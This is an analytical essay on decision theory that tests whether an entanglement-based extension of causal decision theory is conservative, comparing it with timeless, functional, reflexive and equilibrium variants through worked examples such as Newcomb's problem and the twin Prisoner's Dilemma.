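This variant requires the two agents to agree on both decisions being considered but lets them differ on everything else. As in the strong version, an agent is therefore entangled with herself across different decisions. As in the weak version, a difference in taste for chocolate doesn't matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The author noted that entanglement is no longer transitive under this variant and didn't know what problems this would cause.

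Two agents and two decisions are enough for a counterexample. Suppose that Ana and Ben act as follows whatever they believe:

| | Dessert | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Chocolate | Cooperate |
| Ben | Vanilla | Cooperate |

Entanglement is not transitive. Ana choosing dessert is entangled with Ana in the dilemma, because she agrees with herself on both decisions. Ana in the dilemma is entangled with Ben in the dilemma, because they agree on the only decision involved. But Ana choosing dessert is not entangled with Ben in the dilemma, because that would require Ana and Ben to agree on dessert as well, and they don't.

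This is a problem for a rule that tells an agent to choose for her whole group, because the group now depends on which node she starts from. In the dilemma, Ana's group contains both of her own nodes and Ben's dilemma node, while Ben's group contains both of his own nodes and Ana's dilemma node, but not her choice of dessert. Ana and Ben are supposed to choose together, but they would set different collections of nodes and might reach different answers.

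Following every chain of entanglements to its end would restore the classes. But the chain here runs from Ana's dessert through both dilemma nodes to Ben's dessert, so one class would contain two dessert choices that always differ. The variant needs another rule for who chooses what, and the author didn't supply one.

### Choosing for the whole class

The causal graph must already contain logical nodes, because the post has no method for adding them. An agent who follows CDT+E then takes these steps:

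1. Find her own decision node in the graph.
2. Compare it with each of the other logical nodes, and keep those she can prove to be entangled with it. The author proposes to do this by matching the syntax trees of the two functions, without running either. Together with her own node, the ones she keeps form her entanglement class, K.
3. For each act open to her, set every node in K to that act in one step, cutting the arrows into all of them.
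4. Work out the consequences as a CDT agent would, and choose the act with the highest expected utility.

The author calls the pairwise comparison simple but inefficient. In a graph with n logical nodes, the agent needs n − 1 comparisons for one decision and up to n(n − 1)/2 to sort the whole graph. Transitivity saves some of these comparisons, since she can compare a new node with just one member of each existing class.

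The post states the rule in words. In the notation used for CDT and TDT, it becomes:

CDT+E: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | do(n = a for every node n in K)) × U(o)

This is the formula for CDT if K contains only the agent's own node; otherwise, the agent performs a joint intervention. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* already gave a slogan version of the rule, that the agent should choose for all other instances of her computation. CDT+E adds a test for which nodes are those instances.

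The formula must require one act for the whole class. In one passage the author tells the agent to select a utility-maximising output for each node in the class, which, taken literally, would let her search over every combination of outputs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, she would then pick the one in which she defects and her copy cooperates, since it pays her 5. The author's discussion of Newcomb's problem shows that this isn't the intention, because the agent there considers only worlds in which both versions of her decide alike.

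Under strong entanglement one act for the whole class no longer makes sense, because the nodes may belong to different decisions and "cooperate" isn't a dessert. The author has each instance of the agent compute the same list of acts, which covers every node in the class. To keep the restriction, we can let the agent choose a function g from decisions to acts and set each node n to g(dₙ), where dₙ is the decision made at that node:

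Strong CDT+E: choose the function g that maximises Σ P(o | do(n = g(dₙ) for every node n in K)) × U(o)

Nodes that face the same decision still have to match, but nodes that face different decisions can differ.

A TDT agent sets a single logical node and lets the nodes below it respond, errors included. A CDT+E agent's joint intervention is similar, but it sets the members of the class directly, which would wipe out any error in them. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is wrong 1% of the time. If his final forecast were in the agent's class, setting it would make him infallible, and one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 instead of $990,000. The test for entanglement keeps the forecast out of the class, because a forecast that is sometimes wrong isn't the same function as the agent's decision. The graph therefore needs one node for the predictor's run of her decision function and another,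 further down, for his forecast. The agent sets the first of these together with her own node, the error stays in place, and the expected utilities are the same as in TDT.

### A worked example with three agents

Ana, Ben and Cal each have $10 and decide separately whether to keep it or put it into a pot. Every contribution pays each of the three people $6 if the rate is high and $4 if it is low, including the person who made it. All of them can see the rate, and each wants only to maximise her or his own money. The graph has arrows from the rate to the three decision nodes, and arrows from the rate and the three decisions to everyone's payoff. The agents are these functions:

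| | Believes the rate is high | Believes the rate is low |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Contribute | Keep |
| Ben | Contribute | Keep |
| Cal | Contribute | Contribute |

Ana compares her row with the other two. Ben's is identical to hers, and Cal's differs when the rate is low, so her class contains her own node and Ben's. If she had seen only high-rate games, she would have watched all three contribute and might have included Cal.

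Suppose the rate is high. If Ana sets both nodes in her class to "contribute", she gives up her $10 and receives $6 from each of three contributions, which leaves her with $18. If she sets both to "keep", she has her $10 and $6 from Cal, or $16, so she contributes. When the rate is low, contributing leaves her with $12 and keeping leaves her with $14, so she keeps her money.

A CDT agent in Ana's position would keep her money at both rates, because she holds Ben's choice fixed and her own $10 never brings her more than $6 back. If q is her probability that Ben contributes, then at the high rate contributing is worth 12 + 6q and keeping is worth 16 + 6q. At the low rate, contributing is worth 8 + 4q and keeping is worth 14 + 4q.

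Ana would also be wrong to put Cal in her class. When the rate is low, she would then compare getting $12 if everyone contributes with getting $10 if nobody does, and she would contribute. But Cal contributes whatever Ana does, so Ana would get $12 when she could have had $14 by not contributing.

The rule's advice to Ana matches her row in the table, and by symmetry its advice to Ben matches his. The example works only because of this match, since a row that conflicted with the rule's advice couldn't describe a CDT+E agent. What such an agent would do depends on who is in her class, which in turn depends on what she would do.

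Ana and Ben have the same beliefs in this example, and the rule becomes less clear if they don't. Suppose the rate is high, Ben has misread it as low, and Ana knows this. They are still entangled, since their rows are the same. If Ana sets both nodes to the same act, as the formula requires, contributing is worth $18 and keeping $16, so she contributes. But according to his row, Ben keeps his money when he believes the rate is low. If Ana sets only what the shared function does when the rate looks high, Ben still keeps his money. Contributing is then worth $12 to Ana and keeping $16, so she keeps her money.

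The author says that the members of a class act together "subject to our respective belief structures", which favours the calculation that leaves Ben's act unchanged. That calculation is also more sensible, because the other credits Ana with a contribution that Ben isn't going to make. It resembles FDT, in which the agent sets the output of her function only for what she has observed. If that calculation is right, the formula for CDT+E is correct only when everyone in the class has the same beliefs. Otherwise, it should set only the nodes of members whose beliefs match the agent's.

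The author's slogan, that the agent should maximise utility "for the equivalence class", is also ambiguous about whose utility counts. It could mean the agent's own utility or the total for the members of the class. The example doesn't reveal this ambiguity because Ana and Ben have symmetrical payoffs, so both readings give the same advice. The advice could differ in a game where one member of the class has more to lose than another. The formulas above use the agent's own utility, as CDT does.

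### When the agent is unsure who is entangled with her

So far Ana has known the other agents' functions exactly. If a CDT+E agent can't prove that another node is entangled with her own, she leaves it out of her class, even if she thinks it is very likely entangled. The author suggests two ways that future work could handle this uncertainty. The graph could contain several alternative logical nodes under one parent, each existing with a probability that depends on the parent. Alternatively, the agent's proof system could assign probabilities to statements of entanglement, although the author knew of no such system for the kind of logic the post uses.

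In either case the agent would average over the classes she might belong to. Let r be Ana's probability that Ben is entangled with her, and suppose that if he isn't, he always keeps his money. When the rate is high, contributing is worth 12 + 6r and keeping is worth 16, so she contributes only if r is greater than 2/3. This uncertainty doesn't threaten transitivity, because the nodes form classes in every case Ana considers possible, even though she may not know which classes they form. This differs from the looser definition, under which agents could be entangled by agreeing on nine sets of beliefs out of ten.

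*Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* takes a different approach to players who believe that their decision procedures are entangled. In its version of the dilemma, the payoffs are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. It uses a theorem of Brouwer's to show that there is always a point at which no player can gain by a small change in any direction open to her. CDT+E does not need an equilibrium among the members of a class, because a single intervention sets all of their choices. It might still need some kind of equilibrium between classes. Ana could treat Cal's behaviour as fixed because his row was so simple, but two classes of CDT+E agents would each have to predict the other's choice.

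The author also connects uncertain entanglement with ethics. An agent who thinks that many other people are probably entangled with her has a reason to ask what would happen if they all acted as she does. This is close to Kant's test of whether one could will a maxim as a universal law. If she is confident only that she is entangled with her past and future selves, she will instead try to maintain good patterns of behaviour throughout her life, which the author compares to virtue ethics.

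## In what sense is the extended theory a conservative extension?

The entanglement post claims to extend CDT conservatively. Here "conservatively" mostly means that the new rule needs no backward causation and no endless loop in which each player models the other. In the more exact sense that logicians give to "conservative extension", the claim holds for the entanglement relation but fails for the rule that uses it.

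### Conservative extensions in logic

Suppose we add new words to the language of a theory T, along with axioms or definitions for them. The larger theory, T′, is a conservative extension of T if it proves everything T proves and nothing else in T's original language.

The entry on definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a predicate G, where "x is G" means that x is greater than 3 and less than 10. If we add G to the language of arithmetic, we can prove that 7 is G, which we couldn't state before. We can also use G to prove a sentence that doesn't contain it, such as that some number lies between 3 and 10. But if we replace "x is G" with "x is greater than 3 and less than 10" throughout such a proof, we get a proof without G. So adding the definition doesn't let us prove anything in the original language that we couldn't prove before.

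Other additions fail this test. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which has two rules: from A we may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" we may infer B. Together, these rules let us infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white". Neither sentence contains "tonk", so the extension isn't conservative. Hjortland and Standefer recount in *inferentialism structure and conservativeness* that Nuel Belnap responded in 1962 by requiring new logical vocabulary to extend the old consequence relation conservatively, which excludes tonk.

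According to the logician Stephen Simpson in *conservative extensions* (1998), logicians care about this property because a conservative addition is only a tool that makes proofs easier, without committing us to anything beyond the original theory. He also defines a weaker property, in which T′ is conservative over T only for a certain class of sentences. T′ may then prove new sentences in the language of T, as long as they fall outside that class.

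### From theorems to verdicts

We can apply this idea to decision theory by treating verdicts as theorems. A decision theory takes a problem, here a causal graph, utilities and a choice, and gives a verdict about what the agent should do. A conservative extension would cover more problems and keep every old verdict. For example, CDT's formula sums over a list of outcomes, so it doesn't apply as written when the outcome is an arrival time that can vary continuously. Replacing the sum with an integral for such cases extends CDT to more problems without changing its earlier verdicts.

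The entanglement relation passes the logicians' test. Once we can describe agents as functions, "a₁ facing d₁ is weakly entangled with a₂ facing d₂" means only that a₁(b, d₁) equals a₂(b, d₂) for every b. We can replace the first expression with the second wherever the first occurs, as we did with G. A CDT agent could therefore learn the definition, sort every node in her graph into entanglement classes, and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

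The rule of CDT+E is a different kind of addition, because it concerns what the agent should do, and CDT already has a rule about that. If we kept both rules, we could prove that she should take one box and that she should take two. Since she can't do both, we would have a contradiction, from which any sentence follows, much as with tonk. We could avoid the contradiction by giving the new rule its own word, "should-E". That extension would be conservative, but an agent who knew that she should two-box and should-E one-box would still have to choose. CDT+E instead replaces CDT's rule with the new one. The result isn't an extension of CDT in the logician's sense, because it lacks some of CDT's theorems.

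### When the two rules must agree

Although CDT+E replaces CDT's rule, the two rules give the same verdicts in many problems. Let m be the agent's own decision node, and suppose that her entanglement class K contains nothing else. The joint intervention then sets one node, so

Σ P(o | do(n = a for every node n in K)) × U(o) = Σ P(o | do(m = a)) × U(o)

If m is simply her act, the right-hand side is CDT's formula and the proof is complete.

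Some graphs have one node, m, for the output of the agent's decision function and another, A, for her act. The proof then has to assume that A always matches m and that m's only outgoing arrow goes to A. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes.

- Setting m to a removes the factor for m. The act then matches m, so A equals a.
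- Setting A to a removes the factor for A. The factor for m remains, but no other variable depends on m now, so its probabilities sum to 1 and drop out.

Both interventions leave the factors for all the other variables, with A equal to a, so every outcome has the same probability under both. CDT+E therefore ranks the acts exactly as CDT does.

The second assumption is necessary. If the graph has an arrow from m directly to the predictor's forecast, K still contains only m, but setting m changes the forecast, while setting A does not. So even when the agent is alone in her class, the extended theory is guaranteed to agree with CDT only if her decision affects the outcome solely through her act.

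In the smoking lesion problem, the agent is the only member of her class and smokes, as CDT advises. She is also the only member whenever she fails to prove any entanglement, so CDT is the default, even when it leads to a worse outcome. For example, she defects against her exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma if her search for a proof runs out of time.

The two rules can also agree when the class is larger, if the other members have no effect on the agent's payoff or too small an effect to change the ranking. Ana's class contained Ben, but she kept her money under both rules when the rate was low.

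Strong entanglement is less conservative, because it puts an agent in the same class as herself at other times. This can change a CDT verdict for the worse even when no predictor or copy is involved. Suppose that last night she expected a dry day and didn't pack her umbrella. This morning it is raining, and she can walk or take the bus. Walking is worth 10 with an umbrella and 0 without one, while the bus is worth 6 either way. A CDT agent treats the missing umbrella as settled and takes the bus. Under the formula for strong CDT+E, she chooses as if she were also setting last night's decision. The best combination is to pack the umbrella and walk, which is worth 10, so she walks and gets soaked, which is worth 0.

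The repair considered for Ana and Ben would help here. If the agent sets only the nodes of members whose beliefs match her present ones, she doesn't set the node for last night's decision, because she expected a dry day when she made it. Without a restriction like this, strong CDT+E isn't conservative even for everyday choices.

### Does timeless decision theory "extend" causal decision theory?

Under CDT, the agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. CDT+E reverses both verdicts, so it does not supply a verdict that CDT lacked in either game.

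Whether an extension is conservative depends on the language we start from, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. CDT's original language had no logical nodes, so a defender of the extension might argue that CDT didn't cover Newcomb's problem with logical nodes. But CDT's formula needs only a graph, a choice and some utilities, so it still applies when the graph has logical nodes. If the agent intervenes only on her own node, the formula still recommends taking both boxes.

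Readers on LessWrong have also argued over whether TDT should be called an "extension" of CDT. One had understood TDT as a rival to CDT, and took "extension" to imply that TDT covers more problems and agrees with CDT wherever CDT gives a well-defined answer. Another replied that the word is accurate because TDT extends CDT from action-determined problems to decision-determined ones. In an action-determined problem, the agent's decision matters to her payoff only through the act she performs, while in a decision-determined problem it can also matter in other ways, such as through a predictor's forecast of her decision. The first reader's side answered that CDT already gives well-defined answers to decision-determined problems, even if those answers are wrong. On this view, a theory applies to a problem if it yields an output that its supporters claim is correct.

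The first reader has the better account of the word. We can say that TDT merely widens the range of CDT only if we first limit CDT to the problems where TDT's supporters think it is right, and two-boxers don't accept that limit. By the same method, we could call EDT an extension of CDT, because the two theories agree when the act causes everything that correlates with it, and we could declare that CDT was meant only for those cases. TDT's supporters also don't usually present it as just a wider version of CDT. *On Functional Decision Theory* sums up the case for FDT, the successor to TDT, as the claim that we need a new theory because standard decision theories get problems such as Newcomb's wrong.

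Still, the second reader had a valid point, which Simpson's weaker property captures. With weak entanglement, CDT+E is conservative over CDT for action-determined problems. In such a problem, the agent's payoff doesn't depend on the other members of her class once her own act is set, so including them in the intervention changes nothing. This result is modest but useful for anyone who worries that a theory built for predictors and copies might have strange implications for everyday decisions about exams or buses.

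### Keeping the rule and changing the graph

One could also defend the claim that one-boxing is an extension of CDT by arguing that CDT's rule is right but causal theorists have applied it to the wrong graph. One commenter on the entanglement post said that CDT one-boxes if it has the right graph. The commenter considered CDT to be only the formula that uses P(o | do(a)), and how the agent arrives at those probabilities to be a separate matter.

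The commenter's graph has arrows from the agent's choice to the prediction, from the prediction to the money, and from the choice to the money. Setting the choice to "one box" then changes the prediction, so one-boxing is obviously right. The argument for the first arrow is that without it, the choice and the prediction would be independent, which contradicts the stipulation that the predictor never errs.

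Another reader answered that the usual graph also has a node for the agent's "innards", whose arrows to her choice and to the prediction account for the correlation. The commenter replied that intervening on the choice would cut its link from the innards, but the link between choice and prediction is unbreakable by stipulation, so the prediction must be an effect of the choice.

An opponent in the thread objected that arrows in a causal graph must follow physical causation, so no arrow can run from a choice to an earlier prediction unless the story involves time travel. The commenter accepted this for the real world but said that the mathematics doesn't require it, and was willing to count a perfect predictor as a kind of time traveller. The opponent replied that graphs with time travel can contain loops, and that two perfect predictors who try to predict each other lead to inconsistency.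 The commenter agreed that a world with two such predictors is probably inconsistent.

The argument for the downward arrow also depends on the predictor being perfect. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the link can break, but hardly anyone thinks this makes Newcomb's problem a different puzzle. The argument also assumes that the predictor would still have been right if the agent had chosen otherwise, which two-boxers deny.

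The problem is worse when an agent faces a copy of herself. If she draws an arrow from her choice to her copy's in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copy has equal reason to draw one back, and causal graphs can't contain loops. Each could use a private graph with her own choice at the top, but the two graphs would be inconsistent about which choice causes the other.

Treating CDT as only a formula also makes the label "CDT" apply too widely. In any problem, we can draw the agent's act as a node with no causes and put everything that correlates with it downstream. Setting the act in this graph gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it, so CDT's formula yields EDT's verdicts, including the advice to give up smoking in the lesion problem. If any graph is allowed, then, EDT counts as a version of CDT. The claim that the rule stays causal has content only if something other than the desired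 verdict determines which graphs are allowed.

### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

Wolfgang Spohn has a principled account of when such an arrow is allowed. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he says he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 but came to find the standard excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, "self-pitying". He wants to keep CDT and still take one box.

Spohn starts by distinguishing an act from the decision that leads to it. An ordinary decision graph contains the agent's possible acts and the events she cares about, but not her decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls a graph that includes the decision "reflexive", because the agent is then thinking about the causes of her own act.

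The difference is easiest to see in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but has no lasting effects. She gets the money whether or not she later drinks, so at noon, with the scan over, she will have no reason to drink. If she can foresee this, it seems she can't form the intention tonight.

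Spohn says that the answer depends on when she decides. If she leaves the decision until noon, it comes too late to influence the scan, and she should refuse the toxin. But the scientist asked her to decide before midnight, and a decision made then causes both the scan result and the drinking. She should therefore decide to drink, since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Deciding, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks the toxin at noon.

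Spohn then applies this to Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Ellery Eells had already put the agent's decision into the graph, along with an unknown common cause that influences both her decision and the prediction. On Eells's account, she knows her own decision situation, and this knowledge screens off her act from the prediction, so she takes both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction.

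| Graph | Main arrows | Advice, according to Spohn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Act → money; prediction → money | Take both boxes |
| Eells | Unknown cause → decision → act; unknown cause → prediction | Take both boxes |
| Spohn | Decision → act; decision → prediction | Take one box |

Spohn supports this with a variant of the smoking lesion. In the usual story, where a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke. In his variant, the desire itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't pass through smoking. He says a rational person would then not smoke, because she would not even have the desire. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles this variant, while two-boxers treat it like the usual story.

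To show that this is still CDT, Spohn turns the reflexive graph back into an ordinary one:

1. Draw the reflexive graph, in which every arrow represents ordinary causation.
2. Remove the decision node. Draw an arrow from each cause of the decision to each of its effects, and an arrow from the act to every other effect of the decision.
3. Cut the arrows into the act.
4. Choose the act with the highest expected utility, using CDT's formula.

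In Newcomb's problem, the second step produces an arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow", left by a common cause that the smaller graph omits, and denies that it represents backward causation. The last step then gives the same expected utilities as TDT, so the agent takes one box.

The direction of the shadow arrow needs a special rule. When Spohn removes an ordinary common cause from a graph, he draws the new arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. Here that arrow would run from the prediction to the act, the third step would cut it, and the agent would take both boxes. He therefore stipulates that the arrows run from the act to the other effects of the decision, even when those effects came first. If the scan took place after the agent drank, the usual rule would draw an arrow from the drinking to the scan, and the third step would not cut it. He sees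 no justification for treating an earlier scan differently, since he holds that the timing of an effect makes no difference to the causal structure.

A two-boxer can accept that the timing shouldn't matter and still draw the opposite conclusion. Drinking doesn't cause the scan result in either case, so perhaps neither arrow should remain. We get this outcome by reversing the second and third steps. If we first cut the arrow from the decision to the act and then remove the decision, the act and the prediction no longer have a common cause, so no shadow arrow appears and the theory recommends two-boxing again. The verdict therefore depends on the order of two operations, each of which is reasonable by itself.

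Spohn also needs to explain how his theory handles the agent's self-knowledge. Like Eells, he assumes that she is certain of the decision situation she is in. For Eells, her act gave her no evidence about the prediction because she had this certainty, and the certainty would have the same effect in Spohn's reflexive graph. Spohn removes it, and everything that follows from it, when he forms the smaller model. He argues that the smaller model contains everything relevant to the choice, and that the larger one adds only her belief that this is her situation. This view of deliberation is defensible, but Eells would presumably not accept it.

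In Spohn's theory, the agent controls her decision. If she instead intervened only on her act in the reflexive graph, she would take both boxes, as would a TDT agent who set only her act. Commenters on the entanglement post noticed that Spohn's decision nodes look much like Yudkowsky's logical nodes.

Spohn's decision nodes nevertheless cover fewer cases than logical nodes. In Spohn's theory, an arrow from a decision to a prediction has to represent a physical influence, such as a predictor observing the agent's character. Unlike Spohn's nodes, a logical node can connect machines with no shared history, such as the Mayan and Chinese multiplying machines, or two agents who happen to run the same program.

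Altair reported that players in Spohn's 2003 version still fail to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Spohn says in his paper on "dependency equilibria" that he extends the result for Newcomb's problem to justify cooperation in the dilemma.

#### Is it still causal decision theory?

Spohn gives two reasons for still calling the extended theory causal decision theory. First, every arrow in the reflexive graph is an ordinary causal arrow. Second, he still denies that purely evidential relations should guide choice in general, as his advice to the smoker with the gene shows. He lets the agent take a correlation into account only when her own decision is its common cause. He adds that two-boxing can't be what defines CDT, since Eells endorses two-boxing and philosophers classify Eells's theory as a version of EDT.

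This answers the worry that a permissive choice of graphs would turn CDT into EDT, because Spohn's condition for adding the unusual arrow excludes the gene. In the LessWrong thread *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, one reader hoped that Spohn hadn't changed CDT and called the result CDT. Eight pages in, the reader thought the paper was leading to "something reasonably classified as a CDT."

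The extended theory is still not a conservative extension of the older one, because it changes the verdict in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same objection against "Spohn's recent spin on causal decision theory", TDT and EDT. His objection concerns an agent who cares only about bringing about the better outcome and knows that two-boxing will do so whether the opaque box is full or empty. She knows that, in the objective sense, she ought to take both boxes, yet under each of these theories she is irrational if she does. The objection applies to any theory that recommends one-boxing, whatever graph it uses.

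Spohn acknowledges a weak point. In the toxin puzzle the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, so her decision can't have caused the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. The comparison makes a standing commitment less mysterious, but it doesn't explain how the predictor detected the commitment, since a belief about bears need not have affected anyone's behaviour beforehand.

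A LessWrong commenter similarly doubted whether anyone can really decide in advance. When the time comes to act, the agent can still ask herself whether to follow through, so her earlier resolution is only a suggestion. Another commenter replied that a program can easily store its decision and carry it out later. That answers the doubt for programs designed this way, but for a person, Spohn has to rely on his strong notion of having decided, which rules out reconsidering.

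### Edges for correlation

The entanglement post also expresses sympathy for the idea that CDT might be correct as it stands. On this view, a CDT agent loses in Newcomb's problem because her graph cannot represent correlation separately from causation. The post therefore suggests adding correlation edges, which seemed to offer more than CDT+E. An agent could learn them from data, and they could represent any invertible relation between two choices, such as when an opponent always does the opposite of what she does, whereas CDT+E covers only agents who act alike.

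A researcher in causal inference replied that people can draw whatever edges they like, provided they define what each kind means, and especially what its absence means. The usual two-headed edge between the agent's act and the prediction stands for a hidden common cause with an arrow to each. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow into the act and doesn't change the prediction's probability, so a CDT agent still takes both boxes, even though the new edge improves her forecasts of what she and the predictor will do.

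The edge would change her choice only if the intervention passed along it to the prediction. As the lesion problem showed, an agent who followed a rule allowing this would also give up smoking for no benefit.

The researcher also described other kinds of edges. An undirected edge can represent two variables that have settled into equilibrium after influencing each other. This differs from a hidden common cause. Suppose there are arrows from A to B and from D to C, and B and C are also linked. If the link is a hidden common cause, A and C are independent given D. If it is a feedback process, they are independent given both B and D. Data can therefore help distinguish the two. But feedback is the wrong model for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has finished before the agent acts.

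An edge could also represent a strict constraint, such as that two outputs are always equal. If we stipulate that the constraint survives an intervention, setting one output sets the other, and the agent takes one box. This is essentially what CDT+E does for the nodes in an entanglement class. It is hard to say which constraints survive, and correlations in the data don't determine this.

Another commenter in the same discussion illustrated this with a case in which a predictor examined the agent before she was born and gave her a cancer-causing lesion if and only if he expected her to smoke. The statistics could be exactly those of the original lesion problem, but this is Newcomb's problem with different prizes. A TDT agent smokes in the original problem but abstains in this one, because she treats the prediction as depending on the output of her computation. An agent who learned her correlation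 edges from frequencies alone would draw the same edge in both problems and so would have to behave the same way. Entanglement at least lets her also check whether anyone ran her decision function.

### Equilibrium CDT

*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that one version of CDT is already close to FDT. It starts from the philosopher James Joyce's principle that an agent should act on her assessment of her options only if it uses all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence from her own inclinations. As she leans toward an act, she updates her view of what a predictor expected, and she continues until her beliefs and inclinations reach equilibrium.

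The example is Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting in the predicted city to kill her. Survival is worth $1,000 to her and the journey costs $1. Let x be the probability that she flees and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Her expected utility is

1000 × (x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y) − x

An equilibrium CDT agent holds y fixed while she considers changes in x. Her expected utility then changes with x at a rate of 999 − 2000y, so she is indifferent when y is 999/2000. Since Death predicts her perfectly, she also sets x equal to y. She therefore flees with probability 0.4995 and expects about $499.50. But Death always finds her, so her true expected utility is about −$0.50, because she pays for the trip about half the time.

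The post then adds a step that is meant to make no causal difference. Instead of picking a city, the agent outputs a number X between 0 and 1. A random process produces another number Z, and she flees if Z is less than X. Death can predict both numbers. If she updates on what Death would have predicted given an output x, she sees that Death will find her whatever happens and that her expected utility is −x. The best choice is X = 0, so she stays in Damascus and saves the fare, as an FDT agent would. The post concludes that equilibrium CDT is unstable under causally irrelevant changes and is a partial version of FDT.

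The calculation is right, and it shows that the equilibrium agent reasons oddly. She requires x and y to be equal but treats them as independent when she decides whether to change x. As a result, she expects $499.50 from a game in which she always dies.

But the added step is not enough to reach FDT's answer, because a strict CDT agent who sets X will hold Death's location fixed, just as she did when choosing a city. She reaches that answer only if she lets Death's location vary with X, which is what she and the FDT agent disagree about. The post's reply to the objection that this is no longer causal is that the equilibrium approach had already weakened the causal element. Joyce could answer that using one's inclinations to learn where Death is differs from supposing that a different choice would have put Death somewhere else.

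The theories clearly differ in Newcomb's problem. An equilibrium CDT agent who notices that she is about to take both boxes concludes that the opaque box is probably empty, but she still takes both.

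## Which games does the extended theory handle differently?

CDT+E can disagree with CDT only when the agent sets a node that CDT would not set and that affects her payoff. This happens in Newcomb's problem and in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, where CDT+E gives a clear verdict. It also happens in Parfit's hitchhiker, but there the verdict depends on a step that the proposal does not specify. The verdicts in the entanglement post rest on verbal arguments rather than a programmed CDT+E agent, so the values below come from applying the formula for weak entanglement.

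### Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by running the agent's decision function on the beliefs she will have when she faces the boxes. The graph then has one node for her choice and another for his run of the function, which is upstream of the forecast.

A CDT agent sets only her own choice. The probability that the opaque box is full stays the same, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A CDT+E agent compares the two nodes, proves that they are entangled, and sets both. If she sets them to "one box", the opaque box is full and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets them to "two boxes", it is empty and she gets $1,000, so she takes one box.

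The author says that TDT gives the same verdict for the same reasons, but that CDT+E needs less human intervention because the agent finds the matching node by searching for a proof. This search may take a lot of computing power, and it works only if the graph already represents the predictor's program as a decision function. If the graph just has a node labelled "forecast", the agent has nothing to compare with her own function.

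Now suppose that the forecast matches the predictor's run with probability q, whichever act the run produces. The values become

One box: q × $1,000,000

Two boxes: (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

The expected payoffs of taking one box and taking both are equal when q × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000, where q is the probability that the predictor is right. The break-even point is therefore q = 0.5005, the same as for an EDT agent. If the opaque box may hold M and the transparent box holds T, the break-even point is 1/2 + T/(2M). With M = $1,000,000 and T = $900,000, the agent would take one box only if the predictor were right more than 95% of the time.

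EDT and CDT+E recommend different choices if the predictor is accurate for some other reason. For example, he might be right 99% of the time because he is good at reading faces, without ever running anything like the agent's function. An EDT agent still takes one box, but a CDT+E agent finds no entangled node, so she takes both. The usual story doesn't explain how the predictor works, and most people who favour one-boxing don't think they need to know. For them, it is a serious limitation that CDT+E's recommendation depends on this detail.

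CDT+E does better than CDT in a variant of Newcomb's problem by Nick Bostrom, which Yudkowsky describes. About half the time, the predictor has already filled the opaque box when the agent chooses. Otherwise, he waits for her choice and puts in the million only if she left the transparent box behind. A second predictor, who has never been wrong, tells her that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will act after her, or she will take only the opaque box and he has already acted.

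Let t be a CDT agent's probability that the predictor hasn't moved yet. Her expected value for one-boxing then exceeds that for two-boxing by t × $1,000,000 − $1,000. She can't settle on either act, because t is 0 if she expects to take one box, which makes her prefer two, and 1 if she expects to take two, which makes her prefer one. A CDT+E agent doesn't have this problem, provided that the predictor runs her function whenever he moves before her. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing $1,000, whether he moves before or after she does.

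### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent defects because she holds her copy's choice fixed. A CDT+E agent who proves that she and her copy are entangled sets both choices at once, so she cooperates to get 3 rather than 1.

If she can't prove entanglement with her opponent, she defects, as a CDT agent would. This protects her from exploitation, but she also misses the gains from cooperating with any opponent whose matching function is too hard to recognise.

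The author suggests that a better agent would demand a proof either that she is entangled with her opponent or that she isn't. According to the author, this requires the principle of the excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. The constructive logic that proof programs such as Coq normally use does not assume this principle. Adding it would let the agent reason by cases, but it wouldn't tell her which case she is in. If the opponent is entangled with her, cooperating is better by 2. If he isn't and his choice is independent of hers, defecting is better by 1 or 2. Since neither act is better in both cases, she needs to know how likely each case is.

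### When entanglement is uncertain

The proposal only sketches how an agent could assign probabilities to entanglement, but suppose she assigns probability r to her opponent being entangled with her, and he defects if he isn't. Cooperating is then worth 3r and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if r is greater than 1/3, as a TDT agent would.

The proposal's actual rule requires a proof, so it can be much more cautious than this. If r is 0.99, cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting is worth 1, but an agent who hasn't found a proof still defects. The rule looks even more cautious with the dollar payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, because when mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays $1,000, cooperation is better whenever r is greater than 0.001.

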